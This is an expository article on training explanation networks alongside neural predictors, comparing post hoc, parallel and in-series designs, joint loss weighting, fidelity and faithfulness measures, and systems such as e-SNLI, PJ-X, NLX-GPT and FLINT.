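# Explanation networks trained alongside a predictor, and the supervision they need

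## A predictor, an explainer and the ways to connect them

A neural network that identifies birds in photographs returns only the name of a species and often a probability. The basis for its answer is spread over millions of numbers that nobody can read directly. One response is to train a second network to supply a reason. For a photograph that the first network labels "woodpecker", the second might return "red head, barred wings". The first network is the predictor, because it produces the answer to the task, and the second is the explainer. Camburu (2020) makes the same distinction between task and explanation modules in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. She adds that builders generally train the two together, so the explainer influences what the predictor learns. Most other work on explaining neural networks starts with an existing network and leaves it unchanged.

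Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, over many examples. The loss measures how far that output is from the desired output. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A hidden layer is a stage between input and output that holds intermediate features learned in training. A frozen network's weights no longer change. Each training photograph has a class label (the species) and, in many of these systems, an explanation label, which is a target explanation for that photograph.

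### Three arrangements

In the post hoc arrangement, the builders train and freeze the predictor before fitting an explainer to it. The explainer receives the photograph, the predictor's answer and sometimes the hidden layers, and outputs a reason. Its loss usually measures how well it reproduces the predictor's behaviour. That loss updates only the explainer, so the predictor's accuracy cannot suffer. LIME, a well-known post hoc method, blanks out parts of one input in many combinations, records the predictor's answer to each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Its explainer is a formula rather than a network, but it also leaves the predictor unchanged.

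A parallel explainer trains in the same run as the predictor, usually on top of shared early layers. Those layers extract features from the photograph. The predictor's last layers use the features to return the species, and the explainer uses them to return the reason. The predictor doesn't use the explainer's output. The explainer's inputs determine which weights each loss updates. Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, worked this out for a classifier of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with an explainer that reports colours, shapes and symbols. If the explainer receives only the shared features, the prediction loss updates the shared layers and the classifier, and the explanation loss updates the shared layers and the explainer. If the explainer also receives the classifier's output, the gradient of the explanation loss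 flows back through that output and can update the classifier too. Kronenberger and Haselhoff suspect that this restricts the classifier. It may also make training unstable because early class outputs are noisy, so they gave the explainer the true class during the first iterations.

Camburu's parallel explainer generates sentences and is given the label as the first word of each. This is the true label during training and the predicted label afterwards. No gradient passes back through that word, so the explanation loss trains the shared layers but not the classifier.

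An in-series explainer produces an explanation that the predictor then uses to compute the answer. For example, the explainer turns the photograph into "red head, barred wings", and the predictor computes the species from the explanation alone or from the explanation and the image together. The explanation loss updates the explainer and any layers below it. The prediction loss updates the predictor, and can also update the explainer if the explanation consists of numbers through which a gradient can pass. The discrete words of a sentence block the gradient, and Camburu trained her two in-series modules separately.

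Results conflict on whether parallel or in-series wiring works better. Kronenberger and Haselhoff's in-series versions classified about 98% of signs correctly, against 91 to 92% for the parallel ones. Their plain classifier without an explainer also reached 92%, but it had about a sixteenth of the parameters, so it is a poor baseline. Camburu's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Her parallel system got 83.96% of the labels right, and her two in-series systems got 81.59% and 81.71%. But when she checked the explanations for correctly labelled cases among the first hundred test cases, she judged about 35% of the parallel system's correct, against 50% and 64% for the in-series systems. She had chosen the parallel model only for its label accuracy and trained the in-series explainers only to produce explanations, so the difference in explanation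 quality can't be attributed to the wiring alone.

On the traffic signs, the parallel explainer got 85% of the attributes right without the label and 87 to 90% with it. This improvement is unsurprising, since most of a real sign's attributes follow from its class, and it is weak evidence that the classifier used those attributes. An explainer that relies on the class is also a worse check on the prediction. Kronenberger and Haselhoff rejected any prediction that did not fit the reported attributes. With the explainer that had no access to the class, accuracy on the accepted signs rose from 92.3% to 98.1%, with 15% rejected. With the best-informed parallel explainer, it rose only from 92.0% to 95.3%, with 10% rejected.

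Surveys use other names for these arrangements, and some of the names conflict. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, put explainers that learn alongside a predictor under "joint training", a branch of what they call "intrinsic" methods. Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divide their "separate module" category into "joint training" and "incremental training", where the explainer is trained after the predictor. They use "intrinsic" for methods that read the predictor's internals and "post-hoc" for methods that use only its outputs. So a network fitted to a frozen predictor is post hoc for Camburu and "incremental" for Rodis and colleagues. Camburu's "self-explanatory model" covers both parallel and in-series explainers. "Self-interpretable" is narrower. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey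 on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, require that a network explain its decisions from its own internal representations without an external explainer, which excludes many parallel designs. They list "ante-hoc" and "explainable-by-design" among the term's synonyms. For language models that write an answer and a reason together, the usual term is "self-rationalising", as in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models* (2024).

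### The joint objective

Joint training updates both networks to lower one combined loss:

L = L_pred + λ · L_expl

Here L_pred measures the error in the class label, L_expl measures the error in the explanation, and λ is a weight that the builder chooses. Ras and colleagues use the same form but put the weight on the prediction loss. Camburu weights the label loss by α and the explanation loss by 1 − α, and settled on α = 0.6, equivalent to λ ≈ 0.67. The larger weight on the label loss does not necessarily favor the label, because her explanation loss is a sum over all the words of a sentence and is much larger to begin with. Interpreting λ therefore requires knowing the scale of both losses.

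The formula has a probabilistic reading. Write x for the input, y for the label and e for the explanation. The system should give high probability to the correct label and explanation together, and the product rule of probability splits that into two factors:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

The product rule gives p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y), where x is the input, y the label and e the explanation. The first factor is a predictor, and the second is an explainer that receives the input and the label. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the joint loss with λ = 1. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (2018) states the learning problem in this form. The product rule also gives p(e | x) · p(y | x, e), which is the in-series arrangement. If we assume the label and explanation are independent given the input, the product becomes p(y | x) · p(e | x),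 which is a parallel explainer without access to the label. *Explaining Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Natural Language* (2021), on software that tells real faces from photographs or masks held up to a camera, matches each of the three formulas to an architecture.

The first two formulas both hold for any distribution, but using them requires different training data. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, point out that p(y | x) contains no e. A predict-first system can therefore train its predictor on every labelled example and keep the scarce explanation labels for the explainer, whereas both factors of the explain-first formula need explanations. On the same kind of sentence-pair task as Camburu's, with explanation labels for only 10% of the examples, their predict-first system reached 90.8% accuracy and the explain-first system 83.9%. A single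 network that writes the label and explanation in one string, which they call a "joint model" in yet another sense of "joint", reached 87.7%. With all the explanation labels, the gap nearly closed, with the predict-first system at 90.8%, the explain-first system at 89.2% and the single network at 90.9%.

The predict-first figure did not change, because Jang and Lukasiewicz's predictor was a separate model that received no explanations. A predictor that shares layers with its explainer lacks this protection. Much of the deficit in the explain-first design arose because they trained its predictor on human explanations and then ran it on generated ones, which are worse. When they trained it on generated explanations for all the labelled examples, accuracy in the 10% condition rose to 90.2%.

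*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) raises a different objection to explaining before predicting. A reason has to support a particular answer, so an explainer that runs before the predictor must implicitly choose a label, with no labels to train on.

What λ does to shared layers is easiest to see in a toy case. Let the shared layer hold a single number, h = u·r + v·t. Here r is +1 if the bird has a red head and −1 if not, and t is +1 or −1 according to whether there is a tree trunk in the background. Red heads and trunks each appear in half the training photographs, independently of each other. The species, y, is +1 for a woodpecker and −1 for anything else; it agrees with the trunk in 90% of photographs and with the red head in only 60%. Both networks simply output h. The predictor's target is y, and the explainer's target is r, because the annotators marked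 red heads. With mean squared error for both, the losses work out as

L_pred = (u − 0.2)² + (v − 0.8)² + 0.32

L_expl = (u − 1)² + v²

and the combined loss is lowest at u = (0.2 + λ)/(1 + λ) and v = 0.8/(1 + λ).

| λ | u (red head) | v (trunk) | L_pred | L_expl | Species right | Red head right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 90% | 50% |
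| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 60% | 100% |

(In the last two columns, the answer is the sign of h.) At λ = 0.6 the layer switches from detecting the trunk to detecting red heads, and so does the predictor, although the predictor's target never changed. The trade-off is this sharp only because the layer holds a single number. If it held two, with separate connections to each network, both losses would reach their minimum at any λ above zero. The predictor would still rely mostly on the trunk, while the explainer would identify red heads without error.

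### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

A predictor can use trunks while its explainer reports heads, so we need more than one term for what makes an explanation good. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explainer's prediction agrees with the predictor's. It applies only where the explanation implies an answer, as "red head" might imply "woodpecker". Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what caused the predictor's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, or how much it resembles one they would give.

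Suppose that in a new set of a thousand photographs, woodpeckers nearly always have red heads and nearly always sit on trunks, and the predictor identifies them by the trunk. The explainer returns "red head" for the woodpeckers, which a birdwatcher finds plausible. The species that the explanation implies matches the predictor's answer on 960 photographs, so fidelity is 96%. But faithfulness is poor, because painting out the trunk and leaving the bird alone changes the predictor's answer. Critics call such an explanation a rationalisation, because it fits the answer without describing how the network reached it. If the explainer returned "bark texture, lower left" instead, the explanation would be faithful, but the birdwatcher would find it absurd. Fidelity can also be low when the explainer correctly reports the trunk every time, if a badly fitted final rule turns "trunk" into "treecreeper"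 on half the photographs.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input, and note that some writers use "fidelity" as a synonym. A high "fidelity" reported in an abstract may therefore refer to either quantity. Camburu contrasts faithfulness with "correctness", meaning that the explanation is a sound argument for the right answer, regardless of what the network did. Correctness is close to plausibility but not identical, since people can find a bad argument convincing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes, as a practical criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. For example, someone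 who has read the explanation "red head" will expect the predictor to answer "woodpecker" for the same bird on a lawn, and will be wrong.

Even when faithfulness has an agreed definition, measures of it can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues show that two common ones can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency measures how little the predictor's score drops when only the named part of the input remains, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when that part is removed. For example, a photograph showing a tree trunk, a red head and barred wings might score 0.90 for "woodpecker". The score might be 0.80 with the trunk alone and 0.50 with the head alone, but 0.85 with the trunk hidden and 0.80 with the head hidden. By sufficiency, "trunk" is the more faithful explanation, with a drop of 0.10 against 0.40. By comprehensiveness, "red head" is more faithful, because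 hiding the head lowers the score by 0.10 and hiding the trunk lowers it by only 0.05. Both calculations are correct, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure has to be justified by how the explanation will be used. This seems right, and it means that a faithfulness score reported without that justification is of little use.

Connecting the two networks does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. The explainer in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) uses the predictor's hidden layers, but it may still not be completely faithful to the predictor because the two networks differ in their last part.

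### Why train the explainer during the predictor's training

Training the explainer alongside the predictor allows the explanations to influence what the predictor learns. A frozen predictor may rely on features that no short explanation can describe, and a post hoc explainer cannot change them. Ji and colleagues add that post hoc methods often need a lot of computation and have difficulty capturing how the network processes its input. In joint training, the explanation loss can push the shared layers towards features that an explanation can name. This happened in the toy case at λ = 1, but in the two-number version of that case the predictor did not change. Ras and colleagues describe the advantage of joint training as being able to learn accurate outputs together with explanations that are optimal under a chosen notion of fidelity. They also mention a smaller benefit, that developers can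 see explanations during training.

Adding an explainer may raise or lower a predictor's accuracy. Camburu's parallel system was about as accurate as the same classifier without an explainer (83.96% against 84.01%), and she cites a question-answering system whose accuracy improved with explanation labels. Where accuracy falls noticeably, she thinks a plain predictor with a post hoc explainer may be the better choice.

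Labels and optimisation are recurring difficulties. Writing out a reason takes an annotator far longer than ticking a class, and Ras and colleagues call suitable data difficult and time-consuming to obtain. Camburu had to collect some 570,000 human explanations before she could train her systems. Some in-series explainers avoid this problem by learning from the class labels alone. Two networks with two losses are also harder to train than one and need more computing power. Researchers must also choose λ, and each value they try requires another training run. Camburu tried nine settings of her weight and kept the one with the best label accuracy, which does not measure the quality of the explanations.

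## Explainers that write sentences

An image captioner turns a photograph into a sentence, which makes it an obvious starting point for an explainer, but a good caption may give no reason for the answer. A sentence about a large bird on the water with a white neck and a black back fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, which can be told apart by the grebe's red eye. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) modified a captioner to mention such distinguishing features. They separate "introspection", which describes how a network computed its answer, from "justification", which describes how the visible evidence fits the answer. They aimed only for justification, so they did not try to make the explanations faithful to the network's computation.

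### Adding the class to a captioner

The classifier in their system recognises 200 North American bird species with 84% accuracy and was fully trained before the explainer's training began. It reduces a photograph to 8,192 numbers, the features at its second-to-last layer, and predicts a species from them. The features and the predicted species go to a sentence generator made of two LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one item at a time. The first LSTM receives the previous word. The second receives the first one's output, the features and the species, and returns a probability for every possible next word. The generator draws a word from these probabilities and repeats until it draws an end marker.

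Hendricks and colleagues give the explainer the species as a vector. To make it, they trained a sentence generator on the photographs and averaged its hidden state over the training sentences for each species, so the vector already contains information about how people describe that bird.

The relevance loss trains the generator to reproduce human sentences:

L_R = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_t log p(w_{t+1} | w_0, …, w_t, I, C)

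Here the w's are the words of a human sentence, I is the image, C is the species and N is the number of sentences in a training batch. (The published formula omits the minus sign needed to minimise the loss.) This is the usual captioning loss with C added. It does not reward "red eye" more than "black back", and the people who wrote the sentences were describing birds, not explaining a classification.

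The discriminative loss applies to a whole generated sentence, w̃. A second network, the sentence classifier, receives only that sentence and estimates the probability of each species. Its weights stay fixed while the generator trains. The reward is the probability that it gives to the correct species, R_D(w̃) = p(C | w̃), and the generator's full objective is to minimise

L_R − λ · E[R_D(w̃)]

where E is the average over the sentences that the generator might produce. Suppose that "a black bird with a red eye" leads the sentence classifier to give 0.6 to the bronzed cowbird, and "a black bird with a pointed beak" leads it to give 0.05. Training then pushes much harder towards the first sentence. Drawing words at random blocks the gradient, so Hendricks and colleagues estimate it with a method from reinforcement learning.

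The researchers removed each part of the system in turn to measure its contribution. CIDEr scores the overlap between a generated sentence and the human sentences for the same photograph, with more weight on rare phrases. The species rank is the position of the correct species when all 200 species are ranked by how closely their human sentences match the generated one. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five systems' sentences for 91 photographs.

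| System | CIDEr (higher is better) | Species rank (lower is better) | Experts' mean rank, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (captioner) | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Species only | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Image and species | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Image, with discriminative loss | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Image and species, with discriminative loss | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

Adding the species to the captioner raises CIDEr by 2.7 points, adding the discriminative loss raises it by 9.9, and adding both raises it by 14.7. Experts who ranked the five systems also put the one with both additions first, but only narrowly. Its average rank was 2.78, and random ranking would give every system an average of 3.0. The system that takes no image, and so returns the same sentence for every photograph of a species, came second. The system with the discriminative loss but no species input came last, behind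 the plain captioner.

A generator that receives the species can also exploit the reward by listing typical features of that species, whether or not the photograph shows them. The sentence classifier identified the species more often from the full system's sentences (59%) than from unseen human sentences (22%). When Hendricks and colleagues supplied the label "painted bunting" with photographs of a Baltimore oriole and a cliff swallow, the sentences mentioned colours that the birds did not have. Only the relevance loss discourages such errors. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a more direct check. A rule-based program extracts phrases such as "speckled feathers" from the sentence, and a critic network estimates whether the image contains them.

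### Hidden layers and pointing

The class label that connects the two networks contains no information about how the classifier chose it. *InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) also connects the explainer to the classifier's hidden layers. The classifier takes the same kind of 8,192 bird features and passes them through one or more hidden layers to predict a species. Barratt joins the input features, the hidden layers and the class probabilities into one vector, r(x), and gives it to a sentence generator. To protect accuracy, he blocks the gradient at r(x) so that the explanation loss can't change the classifier. He trains the explainer only after the classifier stops improving, so the explainer is post hoc in the order of training.

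On the bird photographs, a captioner given only the image features scored 55.5 on CIDEr, and a generator given only the class probabilities scored 68.3. A generator given the full vector scored 73.5 when the classifier had one hidden layer, 82.1 with two, and 54.3 with three. Barratt attributes the drop to overfitting. The two-layer classifier was slightly less accurate than the one-layer classifier, at 79% against 81.5%.

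These scores are weak evidence that the hidden layers represent the classifier's reasoning, though Barratt considers them substantial evidence. They measure how closely the generated sentences resemble those of people who knew nothing about the classifier, and a generator with more information about the bird should describe it better. As in the earlier experiment, knowing the species without seeing the photograph helped more than seeing the photograph without knowing the species. Barratt's lead over Hendricks and colleagues is also hard to interpret. Even his plain captioner scored 32.2 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human sentences, against 29.2 for their full system, so something other than the hidden layers must account for part of the gap.

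*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) explains answers to questions about photographs. A caption is even less useful as a reason here, because "Is this a healthy meal?" and "Is this meal hot?" need different reasons for the same plate of food. The paper's system, PJ-X, first computes an answer from the image and the question. The explainer then uses the image, question and answer to compute an attention map, which gives a weight to each cell of a 14 by 14 grid over the photograph. An LSTM writes the justification from the weighted image features, and the map is the visual half of the explanation. Training includes no target regions, so the map improves only because better weights lead to better sentences.

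For the question task, Park and colleagues trained the answering network first and then froze or fine-tuned it. For a second task, naming the activity in a photograph, they trained both networks jointly. In cases where the answer was correct, judges rated 45.1% of PJ-X's justifications as equal to or better than human ones on questions, and 38.2% on activities. Without the attention map, these figures fell to 40.1% and 21.4%. The same architecture trained on descriptions of the photographs instead of explanations reached 34.5% and 22.9%, so much of the advantage over captioning came from the training text.

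Park and colleagues also compared the attention maps with regions that people had marked as evidence. On the activity task, the rank correlation was 0.39 for the explainer's map and 0.01 for the answering network's map. They present this as a success for training on explanations, and it does show that the explainer's map was more plausible. But the answering network's map is the one that contributed to the answer, so the explainer highlighted better evidence than the answering network had used. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the system may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies its decision.

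PJ-X's explanations were still informative about its answers. Park and colleagues showed people the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, and asked whether the system had been right. It had been right in half the cases. On the question cases, people judged 57.5% correctly without an explanation and 70% with one. On the activity cases, they judged 51.5% correctly without an explanation and 80.5% with one. An explainer that receives the system's answer can produce this result by writing a sentence that fits the answer even when it is wrong. For example, when the system mislabelled a photograph as vacuuming, the explanation also described vacuuming.

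### Explaining before or after the answer

All these systems answer before they explain. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) tested both orders with the parallel and in-series systems described earlier, which label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one pair, the first sentence has an adult holding a stick and the second has an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the human explanation is that holding a stick takes a hand.

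In the parallel system, which explains after predicting, an LSTM turns each of the two sentences into a vector. The system combines the two vectors with their absolute difference and their product, and passes the result to a classifier and a sentence generator. In the two in-series systems, a second network predicts the label from the explanation alone. One in-series system has a plain generator, and the other adds attention, which lets the generator weight individual words of the two sentences as it writes.

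The in-series systems were about two points less accurate than the parallel system at predicting labels, but their explanations were better. Explanations were correct in 49.8% of cases for the plain generator and 64.27% for the attention version, against about 35% for the parallel system. Camburu and colleagues gave partial credit when an explanation included only some of the required points. For the parallel system, they counted only the 80 of the first hundred test pairs that it labeled correctly.

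Attention raised the quality of explanations by 14 points without changing how the networks were connected, so the order of the two steps only partly accounts for explanation quality. It barely changed label accuracy. Camburu and colleagues conclude that there is more reason to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons when it is predicted from the explanation. This is true in that the label depends only on the explanation. But without attention, about half of the explanations were wrong or incomplete while more than 80% of the labels were right, so the second network must often have reached the right label from a flawed explanation.

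The label network could predict labels from human explanations alone, with 96.83% accuracy, because the wording often reveals the label. Camburu and colleagues warn that this is a property of their data. A predictor given only the explanation "A woman is a person", for example, cannot tell whether it explains why a woman in the park entails a person in the park or why she contradicts the claim that nobody is there.

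Another of their experiments supports asking for explanations. Classifiers can often guess the label from the second sentence alone, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" are common in contradictions. A network given only that sentence got 66 of the first hundred labels right. A similar network trained to write explanations from it scored 6.83 out of a hundred. At least for networks of this kind, correct explanations are much harder to produce from such regularities than correct labels. Explanations also fail sooner than labels on unfamiliar material. Without further training, the parallel system got 57% of labels right on sentence pairs from a wider range of sources, but only 1.92% of its explanations for those correct labels were correct.

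The grading also casts doubt on the automatic scores in this literature. BLEU counts word sequences that a generated sentence shares with human ones. The parallel system scored 22.40, and one human explanation compared with two others scored 22.51. The system therefore nearly matched a person on BLEU, even though about two-thirds of its explanations were wrong. Camburu and colleagues dropped BLEU as a measure of quality for this reason. METEOR and CIDEr also reward resemblance to human text, so the bird results should be read with the same caution.

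### Tying the text to the class

A parallel explainer can write a sentence that supports a different answer from the predictor's. Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, tried to prevent this with an extra term in the loss. Their Generative Explanation Framework predicts a product's overall rating from a long review, and a generator uses the same encoded text to write short positive, negative and neutral comments as the explanation. Liu and colleagues argue that the basic loss, L, which is the joint loss with λ = 1, leaves the comments nearly independent of the rating.

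Their remedy begins with another classifier, trained in advance to predict the rating from human comments alone. During training it receives the generated comments and, separately, the human ones. This gives three probabilities for the correct rating: p_pred from the predictor, p_classified from the generated comments and p_gold from the human comments. The explanation factor is

EF = |p_classified − p_gold| + |p_classified − p_pred|

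and the final loss for each review is L + L · EF, or L · (1 + EF). Suppose the predictor gives the correct rating 0.7 and the human comments give it 0.8. Generated comments that give 0.75 produce a factor of 0.1, so the loss grows by a tenth. Comments that give only 0.3 produce a factor of 0.9, and the loss nearly doubles.

The factor is less strict when the predictor is wrong. If the human comments give the correct rating 0.8 and the predictor gives it 0.2, the factor is 0.6 for any generated comments that give that rating a value from 0.2 to 0.8. The generated comments can therefore agree with the human comments, the predictor or neither without changing the factor. Only a predictor closer to the human comments can bring the factor below 0.6, so in these cases the factor does more to correct the predictor than to make the explanation follow it.

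The gains were modest. Accuracy over nine possible ratings rose from 42.58% to 43.67%, a difference of about 15 of the 1,356 test reviews. Judges preferred comments from the version trained with the new loss in 51% of comparisons and comments from the old version in 42%, with ties in the rest. They compared only reviews that both versions had rated correctly, so the results don't show whether the text follows the predictor's rating when that rating is wrong. In a second experiment, the explanation was a set of five scores for parts of a flight, such as seats and food, and overall accuracy rose by one to two points.

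Human comments alone predicted the product rating correctly in only 46.73% of cases, compared with 96.83% for human explanations of sentence pairs. The explanations limit how closely text can be linked to a class. For example, a list of a laptop's good and bad points is compatible with several ratings.

### One network for the answer and the reason

Large pre-trained language models made much of this specialized architecture unnecessary. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used T5, a model that receives text and returns text for every task. To request an explanation, they put the word "explain" before the input, and the target output was the label followed by the explanation, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". For examples without an explanation, they left out "explain" and trained on the class label alone. The architecture and the loss were the same as for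 any other text task.

The model still predicts the label before it writes the explanation. Because it generates text from left to right, the explanation cannot influence the label, although training on explanations may have changed the weights that produce the label. In the notation of the joint objective, the model uses one set of weights to compute both p(y | x) and p(e | x, y).

On Camburu and colleagues' sentence pairs, the 11-billion-weight version of Narang and colleagues' model got 92.3% of labels right. Crowd workers accepted 90% of its explanations, but only 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. These ratings are not comparable with the hand grading of the earlier systems, because the workers judged only whether an explanation supported the predicted label. Narang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to starting with a model that could already write fluent text,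 so it does not show that one network is better than two. Pre-training also reduced the need for explanation labels. With only 100 of them, the large model had a higher BLEU score than Camburu and colleagues' systems.

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) argued explicitly against a separate predictor in *NLX-GPT*. An extra network for the answer can add as many as 300 million weights, and they argue that because it works independently of the text generator, the explanation is disconnected from the reasoning behind the answer. NLX-GPT has a frozen image encoder and one small language model, which writes the answer and the explanation as a single sentence joined by "because". Sammani and colleagues compared it with PJ-X and with e-UG, a stronger system with separate answering and explaining networks. The first task below is answering questions about photographs, and the second is the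 sentence-pair task with a photograph in place of the first sentence.

| System | Networks | Questions: answers correct | Questions: human score for explanations | Image and sentence: answers correct | Image and sentence: human score for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | two | 76.4% | 65.4 | 69.2% | 59.6 |
| e-UG | two | 80.5% | 71.5 | 79.5% | 68.9 |
| NLX-GPT | one | 83.1% | 83.2 | 73.9% | 67.4 |

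The single network did clearly better on questions, but on the second task e-UG was 5.6 points more accurate and its explanations scored slightly higher. Pre-training complicates this comparison too, because Sammani and colleagues first trained NLX-GPT on a large collection of image captions. Without that step, it scored 89.2 on CIDEr for the question task, close to the 88.8 of an older two-network system.

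Sammani and colleagues also report that NLX-GPT runs 15 times faster than the best earlier system. Removing the answering network probably explains little of the speedup, because the three older systems in their comparison have different answering networks, yet all take between 910 and 930 milliseconds per example. All three also detect objects in the image first, a step that NLX-GPT omits.

The design does not support the stronger claim that an explanation from the same network is connected to the reasoning behind the answer. Sharing weights makes a connection possible, but the training loss only rewards text that resembles human explanations. Narang and colleagues are more careful, conceding that their own single network could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

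Convenience has favoured the single network all the same. Of the three systems whose explanations *The Illusion of Competence*, a user study, evaluated in 2024, two were single networks: NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX, a version of it trained on several explanation datasets at once. The third was PJ-X. (*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) fine-tuned all of them itself.)

### Where a separate explainer remains

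A separate explainer still makes sense when the predictor has to stay as it is. Even NLX-GPT can be used this way, since it can explain another system's answer if that answer is placed after the question. A separate explainer is also useful when people disagree about the label and the explanation should express one person's view.

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, studied the second case with sentence pairs that four annotators had each labelled and explained. Their classifier joins three vectors, which represent the text, the annotator, and the annotator's age, education and other details, and predicts the labels that this annotator would choose. They compared two explainers built on the same language model. The first receives a text prompt with the sentence pair, a description of the annotator and the classifier's probabilities for the three labels. The second,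 the "prefixed bridge", also receives the classifier's internal representation, the joined vector, which a small network converts into extra input vectors placed before the prompt. The classifier is frozen while the bridge and the language model train, so both explainers are post hoc.

The bridge's explanations were closer in meaning to the annotators' own than the prompt-based explainer's were, with similarity scores of 53.4 and 51.0. The prompt-based explainer was marginally closer in wording, at 24.5 against 24.0. The predicted label sets matched the annotators' exactly in 92.4% of cases with the bridge and 92.2% with the prompt, a difference of less than one annotation in a test set of 199. Sarumi and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the patterns only indicative, because the data cover four annotators and 50 test pairs.

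The largest effect Sarumi and colleagues report is an increase in macro-F1, a measure of label quality averaged over the labels. An earlier version of the classifier, without explanations, scored 70.5, while the new systems scored 92.3 and 93.9. They credit explanation modelling for the improvement, but neither explainer can change the classifier's weights, because one has no differentiable connection to the classifier and the other trains while the classifier is frozen. Some other difference between the old and new experiments is a more likely cause.

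The published examples show one weakness of passing the classifier's output as text. For a claim that investment in finance explains most of the growth in productivity, the prompt-based explainer generated the correct objection, that the source credits information technology. It also copied the three label probabilities from its prompt into the explanation. The bridge's output included the same objection without the probabilities, but added that the role of finance was unknown.

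## Explainers that learn their own concepts

The sentence-writing explainers learned from text that people had written for individual training examples. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Jayneel Parekh, Pavlo Mozharovskyi and Florence d'Alché-Buc describe an explainer that needs only class labels. Their system, FLINT, trains an image classifier and an explainer together, and the explainer learns its own visual features, called attributes. An explanation is a short list of the attributes that contribute most to the answer. The attributes have numbers instead of names, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one responds to, such as wheels for attribute 29.

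### From hidden layers to a list of attributes

FLINT's explainer passes the output of one or two of the predictor's later hidden layers through a small network of about three layers. This network returns J numbers, where J is between 24 and 36 in the main experiments. Each number, φ_j(x), is zero or positive and gives the strength of attribute j in the image x. A linear layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these strengths, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The explainer therefore makes its own class prediction, g(x), which can differ from the predictor's, f(x).

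The contribution of attribute j to the predicted class c is φ_j(x) · w_j,c, where w_j,c is the weight that connects them. The relevance score divides this by the largest contribution of any attribute, ignoring signs:

r_j = φ_j(x) · w_j,c / max_i |φ_i(x) · w_i,c|

Take an invented photograph, four attributes and two classes.

| Attribute | Strength | Weight for woodpecker | Contribution to woodpecker | Relevance | Weight for treecreeper | Contribution to treecreeper |
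|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.45 | −0.15 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The scores are 3.75 for woodpecker and 2.40 for treecreeper, so the explainer assigns woodpecker a probability of 79%. With a cut-off of 0.2, the explanation consists of attributes 1 and 2. Attribute 3 has the largest weight but is absent from the photograph.

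The relevance formula uses only the weights for the predicted class, so it can count an attribute as a reason for that class even when the attribute favours a rival. Attribute 2, for example, counts as a reason for "woodpecker", although it adds more to the score for treecreeper. Without it, the probability of woodpecker would rise to 84%.

Averaging r_j over all the images that receive a given class shows which attributes matter for the class as a whole.

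### The loss terms

FLINT adds three terms to the predictor's usual classification loss:

L = L_pred + β · L_of + γ · L_if + δ · L_cd

The fidelity-to-output term makes the two predictions agree:

L_of = −Σ_x g(x) · log f(x)

The dot means multiplying the two outputs class by class and adding the results. The term is smallest when both networks put all their probability on the same class. Its gradient also reaches the predictor, so the loss can fall either because the explainer gets better at imitating the predictor or because the predictor becomes easier to imitate. *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (2025) uses the same kind of term for a predictor that estimates whether software contains a defect, based on measurements of the software. It compares this to knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs.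 The teacher is normally fixed, but here it also learns, which the paper argues benefits both networks.

The fidelity-to-input term uses a decoder, d, a further network that tries to rebuild the image from the attributes alone:

L_if = Σ_x (d(Φ(x)) − x)²

Φ(x) is the list of all J strengths. Rebuilding the image from this list is meant to tie the attributes to patterns in the image, because a list that encodes only the class has too little information to rebuild the pixels well.

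The last term promotes conciseness (few active attributes in any one image) and diversity (different attributes in different images):

L_cd = Σ_x E(Φ(x)) − E(Φ̄) + η · Σ_x ‖Φ(x)‖₁

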